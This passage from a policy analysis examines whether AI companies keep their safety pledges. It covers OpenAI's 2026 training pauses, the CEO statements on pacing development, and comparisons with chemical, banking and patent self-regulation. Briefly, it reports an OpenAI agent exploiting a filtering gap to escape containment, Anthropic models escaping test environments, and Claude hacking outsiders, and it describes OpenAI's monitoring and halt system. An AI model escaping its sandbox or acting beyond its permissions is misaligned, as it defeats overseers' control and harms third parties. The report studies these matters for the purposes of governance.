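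| Length | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | 11 days |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | ChatGPT and the public programming interface |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at the critical level. But OpenAI paused when it had only preliminary evidence about Astra, and did not formally place the model at that level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. The August post describes the company's new approach as one that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and does not present the pause as a framework requirement.

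The September pause is slightly harder to classify. In August OpenAI had adopted a procedure for its new monitoring system, under which staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not dismiss an alert about it within 30 minutes. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that on 20 September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later. The agent had exploited a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups. The procedure can explain why staff would stop that one run, but OpenAI also paused work across its most capable models and decided never to restart the run.

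OpenAI started writing a general rule only afterwards. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, and that a framework was still in preparation. When it announced the pause, the company had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It published no test for that confidence, so when it resumed on 1 October, outsiders could not check whether it had met its condition. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that advanced training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

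Both pauses set the companies back competitively. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI therefore stopped without any assurance that its closest rival would do the same. Anthropic later reported three cases in which its models had escaped test environments. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

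The monitoring may turn out to cost OpenAI more than the pauses. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. For a workload that runs all year, that equals

$$0.20 \times 365 = 73$$

extra days of computing. This cost continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the system, so it will tempt managers again whenever chips are scarce.

The pauses cost little immediate revenue because customers could still use the existing products. Astra was on the market by 11 September, and Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing would even have helped meet this demand if OpenAI had used idle training chips to serve paying customers, but there is no public evidence that it did. Its decision in late September to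 hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was a more direct sacrifice, because it at least postponed sales of a model the company had already built.

OpenAI deserves credit for pausing before a law or written commitment clearly compelled it to. But both pauses lasted two weeks or less and followed an embarrassing containment failure. Neither shows how OpenAI would behave if a safeguard took a year to build while rivals kept training.

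### The September statements

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, the leaders of four AI companies endorsed slower development. Amodei went first, warning in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz (2026) records the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

| Leader | What he endorsed | Conditions |
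|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Pacing the development of the most advanced models | Democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China; outside evaluators should work inside the companies |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None that day; he later called for American and Chinese companies to test each other's models |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | Safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards; pacing does not mean stopping |
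| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's essay | "The details need working through" |

Kanchwala reported Altman's conditions in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The day before the four statements, Siddiqui reported that Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

Amodei's condition about China works like a competitor clause applied to a whole country. Like the delay that Anthropic still promises if it has a clear lead, the slowdown could last only as long as the lead over China, so the time available for it shrinks as Chinese models improve. His worry about losing the lead is reasonable, but outsiders cannot measure the lead precisely, and the companies that would have to slow down are among those best placed to estimate it.

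None of the three replies named a date or an amount by which a company would slow down, so they were closer to statements of support than to pledges. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Altman also announced that day that OpenAI would not list on the stock market in 2026, a decision a company might find costly. He said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

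Most of what followed concerned outside checks on the companies. Within three days OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would make companies accept evaluators inside their development process. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test models before release, although those talks had begun earlier, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves; someone also has to make the companies fix what the testers find.

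OpenAI went furthest towards an actual limit. In October, it promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In November, it let in its first outside assessors. On 30 November, it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text.

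That proposal came 11 weeks after the September statements. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to prove to pass it. OpenAI was still asking for shared limits at the end of November, so the companies evidently had not agreed on any. Anthropic had by then told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. OpenAI's pause in late September does not meet Sacks's dare either, because OpenAI paused in response to a particular security failure.

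### Calvin and Amodei on Anthropic's record

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode posted a list of nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list and reprints Amodei's reply.

Four of Calvin's items concerned the race. Anthropic was designing its own chips, had agreed to buy $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on speeding up AI research, and had Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Two more concerned its commitments: the end of the unilateral pause and the separate compliance framework, which Calvin said placed no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. The other three concerned its dealings with the public and the government. In a letter it later walked back, Anthropic had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood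 as the result of a misconfiguration. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also shared a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law.

Amodei answered that the first four items were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. He defended the changed commitments as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the last three matters better. He then listed choices that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer, including support for SB 53, strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He said these "far outweigh" Calvin's examples.

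Mowshowitz agreed that the choices had been expensive, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced several of them. Amodei acknowledged that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each. Some are easy to see. Anthropic gives up little by supporting export controls, which is also on his list, if the controls mainly hold back Chinese competitors.

Adding up the two lists does not help someone who relied on a particular promise. The gift of stock does not compensate a researcher who joined Anthropic because of its pause commitment. Most of Amodei's examples are also not kept pledges, because the company had not promised those things beforehand. The two clearest exceptions are the limits in the Pentagon contract and the biological filters, which Anthropic built to meet its 2023 policy. Anthropic had earlier called the burden of those filters reasonable, while Amodei now called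 his examples "very costly". The descriptions could both be accurate if the company had tightened the filters since.

Amodei's explanation of the strategy is more useful for predicting what Anthropic will do. He wrote that the company raises standards for the whole industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. A company that believes this can accept a lost contract, a two-month delay or an expensive filter, because it remains a leader afterwards. But it has a principled reason, as well as a commercial one, to refuse any sacrifice that would make it fall behind, such as a long pause while rivals continue.

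The next month, So8res (2026) objected in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that a company building a dangerous technology because it expects to be safer than its rivals also has a duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary. Amodei can point to his essay and to SB 53 as efforts to do so, but So8res offers a television interview that September as a counterexample. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans, and by So8res's account, Amodei changed the subject.

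## What larger samples from other industries show

The software and AI cases are few, and most became known because a company broke a promise or gave something up to keep one. These cases can't show how often pledges hold, or how the same companies would have behaved without a pledge. In other industries, researchers have compared hundreds of companies that made a pledge with similar companies that did not.

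### Responsible Care before outside checks

The American chemical industry started the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of the public viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% in 1980. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, much as an AI company does under its safety framework.

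King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used a federal register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of those companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

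To make the plants comparable, King and Lenox first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal rules. That is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of the alcohol would score

$$10 \times 1 + 10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = 12$$

They then predicted each plant's score from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far the real score was above or below the prediction. This method compared a large fibre plant with other fibre plants, not with small makers of industrial gases.

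Companies that polluted heavily for their size and branch of industry were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

The safer conclusion is that members did no better than non-members, rather than that they did worse. The gap in relative emissions was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

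King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. The association had never expelled a company for ignoring the programme, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company that did very little could use the same label as one that did a lot. The nuclear industry's self-policing body, by contrast, twice passed its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But nuclear operators were also fewer and competed less, so the comparison does not prove that penalties made the difference.

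The result is a warning about unenforced AI safety frameworks. The study would be hard to repeat on AI companies, because they have no equivalent of the emissions register, and Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

Responsible Care seems to have done more for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

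The difference may arise because an accident wrecks a company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, an AI company is more likely to keep a promise to protect its model weights from theft than a promise to prevent harm that falls mainly on outsiders.

### What certification added

Members of Responsible Care have had to obtain certification from outside auditors since 2005. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry showed some resistance to the earlier findings at first, but then responded constructively and designed a system for disciplining companies that did not comply. He cites newer research suggesting that the changes had worked, but it came out in 2005, too early to test the certification requirement.

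Two later studies did test it, by comparing how members' and non-members' plants changed between 1996 and 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Either study could have missed a small improvement, but a large one should have shown up.

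The auditors may have been wrong to check companies' management systems instead of their emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained in an early draft of their study that a company had to show it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. By 2002 the law also covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for certification to improve.

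Readers of an outside review of an AI company should therefore check whether the reviewers tested the models and safeguards or only confirmed that the company followed its own procedures. METR, for example, tested an OpenAI model directly in June 2026.

Chemical companies benefited from joining their industry's self-regulation programme whether or not they cut their pollution. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one company did less harm to the others after the programme began. Fewer inspections may have been reasonable if members had fewer accidents. But a legislator who offers AI companies lighter supervision for signing a pledge may be rewarding companies that don't keep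 it.

### When companies that promise to police themselves do so

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested whether American industrial facilities that had committed to regulate themselves followed through more often under some kinds of enforcement than others. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act.

Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. The scrutiny of competitors matters most for a pledge under market pressure, because a company risks less by spending money on compliance if its rivals cannot quietly save the same money by cheating.

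Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This doesn't necessarily contradict King and Lenox, who thought Responsible Care needed sanctions. A regulator can inspect a whole industry regularly without threatening any particular company, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. They think a threat can undermine a company's own sense of obligation, which close supervision can support. Alternatively, regulators may have threatened the facilities that were already least willing to comply.

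Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. An investor can apply this fairly directly to AI companies by giving less credit to a new pledge from a company that has been careless about its earlier pledges or legal duties.

The finding about surveillance is harder to apply to AI. Clean Air Act inspectors could check a facility's compliance with an established law, whereas California's SB 53 mainly holds a company to a framework it wrote itself. The study therefore supports adding inspectors to laws like SB 53, but it does not show that pledges would hold in a country without such a law.

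### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance started in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative. Its members promised to bring their lending and investment portfolios to net zero emissions by 2050. They also had to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

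Big banks began leaving the alliance in late 2024, first in the United States and then in Canada and elsewhere. In April 2025 the alliance gave its remaining members more flexibility in setting climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). But in August its steering group proposed replacing membership with guidance, and UNEP FI (2025) announced that activities would pause while members voted. They approved the change, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

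The sources mostly describe political and legal pressure, not competition. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) dates the start of the departures to Donald Trump's election victory, and Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) mentions American lawmakers' allegations that membership broke antitrust rules. Singapore Law Watch (2025) reports that banks feared lawsuits. A bank could avoid the cost of such a lawsuit by leaving, so that cost belongs in G, the gain from breaking the pledge, in the inequality at the start.

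Competition may still have contributed. A bank that limits its lending to oil companies can lose that business to banks outside the alliance, and it can lose more as other members leave. If competition had been the main problem, though, banks would likely have dropped their own climate targets when they left. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reported in 2025 that, of the six largest American banks, only Wells Fargo had abandoned its targets. Singapore's three banks also continued with their plans after the alliance closed.

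That is only weak evidence for the legal and political explanation, because a bank can easily keep a 2050 target on its website. The Sierra Club, which campaigns against fossil fuels, judged the banks' targets inadequate and found that the banks were still financing new projects.

A similar group for asset managers survived by giving up its central promise. It suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025). That October, it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

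The alliance is a single case, well known because it collapsed, so it can't show how often joint pledges fail. It does show a legal weakness that AI companies would share. A joint promise should protect each company from being undercut by the others, but competitors who agree to limit their business risk antitrust claims. King and Lenox noted that antitrust law also restricts how a trade association can punish its members. The AI leaders who endorsed slower development in September 2026 would face this problem if they agreed on limits, unless a government authorised the agreement or imposed the limits itself. Until then, a customer is safer relying on a promise each company made separately, because that promise can remain in force if the group dissolves.

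### Patent promises that outsiders can enforce

Courts have enforced promises that patent owners made to standards bodies on behalf of companies that were not party to them. Technical standards such as Wi-Fi often depend on patented inventions. Manufacturers can choose an alternative to an invention before it goes into a standard, but once they have all built products around the standard, the patent owner can demand far more than the invention was worth. Standards bodies therefore often require patent owners to promise licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms.

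This is the timing problem again. The patent owner makes the promise when it wants its patent included in the standard, and has the most to gain from breaking it after everyone else has adopted the standard.

Motorola made RAND promises to two standards bodies about its patents on Wi-Fi and on H.264, a video format. It then asked Microsoft for royalties of 2.25% and went to court in the United States and Germany to stop sales of Microsoft products that used the patents. Microsoft, which had sued in 2010, argued that both the demand and the lawsuits broke Motorola's promises. Microsoft was not a party to those promises, but the trial court held that they formed a contract that users of the standards could enforce, according to the National Law Review.

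The judge determined a reasonable royalty, and a jury then found that Motorola had broken its contract. The jury awarded Microsoft $14.52 million for legal fees and the cost of relocating operations, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result in *Microsoft Corporation v. Motorola, Inc* (2015). Even after making such a promise, a patent owner can still seek to block sales by a company that refuses a reasonable offer, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Provides Guidance on RAND Licensing Obligations*.

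Motorola's promise was enforceable because it had features that most AI pledges lack. Motorola made it to a particular organisation and got a valuable place in the standard in return. Those it protected were easy to identify, and one of them could afford to fight for years. A judge could test whether Motorola's demand was "reasonable", a term that sounds as vague as many safety pledges, by comparing it with what other patent licences cost. There is no comparable market price for judging whether a safeguard against a dangerous model is adequate.

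An AI company could copy part of this arrangement by promising a customer or an industry body that it will run specified tests before each release, in return for a contract or a certificate, and by naming the other organisations that may sue if it does not. This would suit a promise to test or to publish better than a promise to prevent catastrophe. Microsoft waited almost five years for the appeal court's decision, and money could make up for most of what it had lost. People harmed by a model that a company should never have released could not wait that long, and money would not make up for most of what they had lost.
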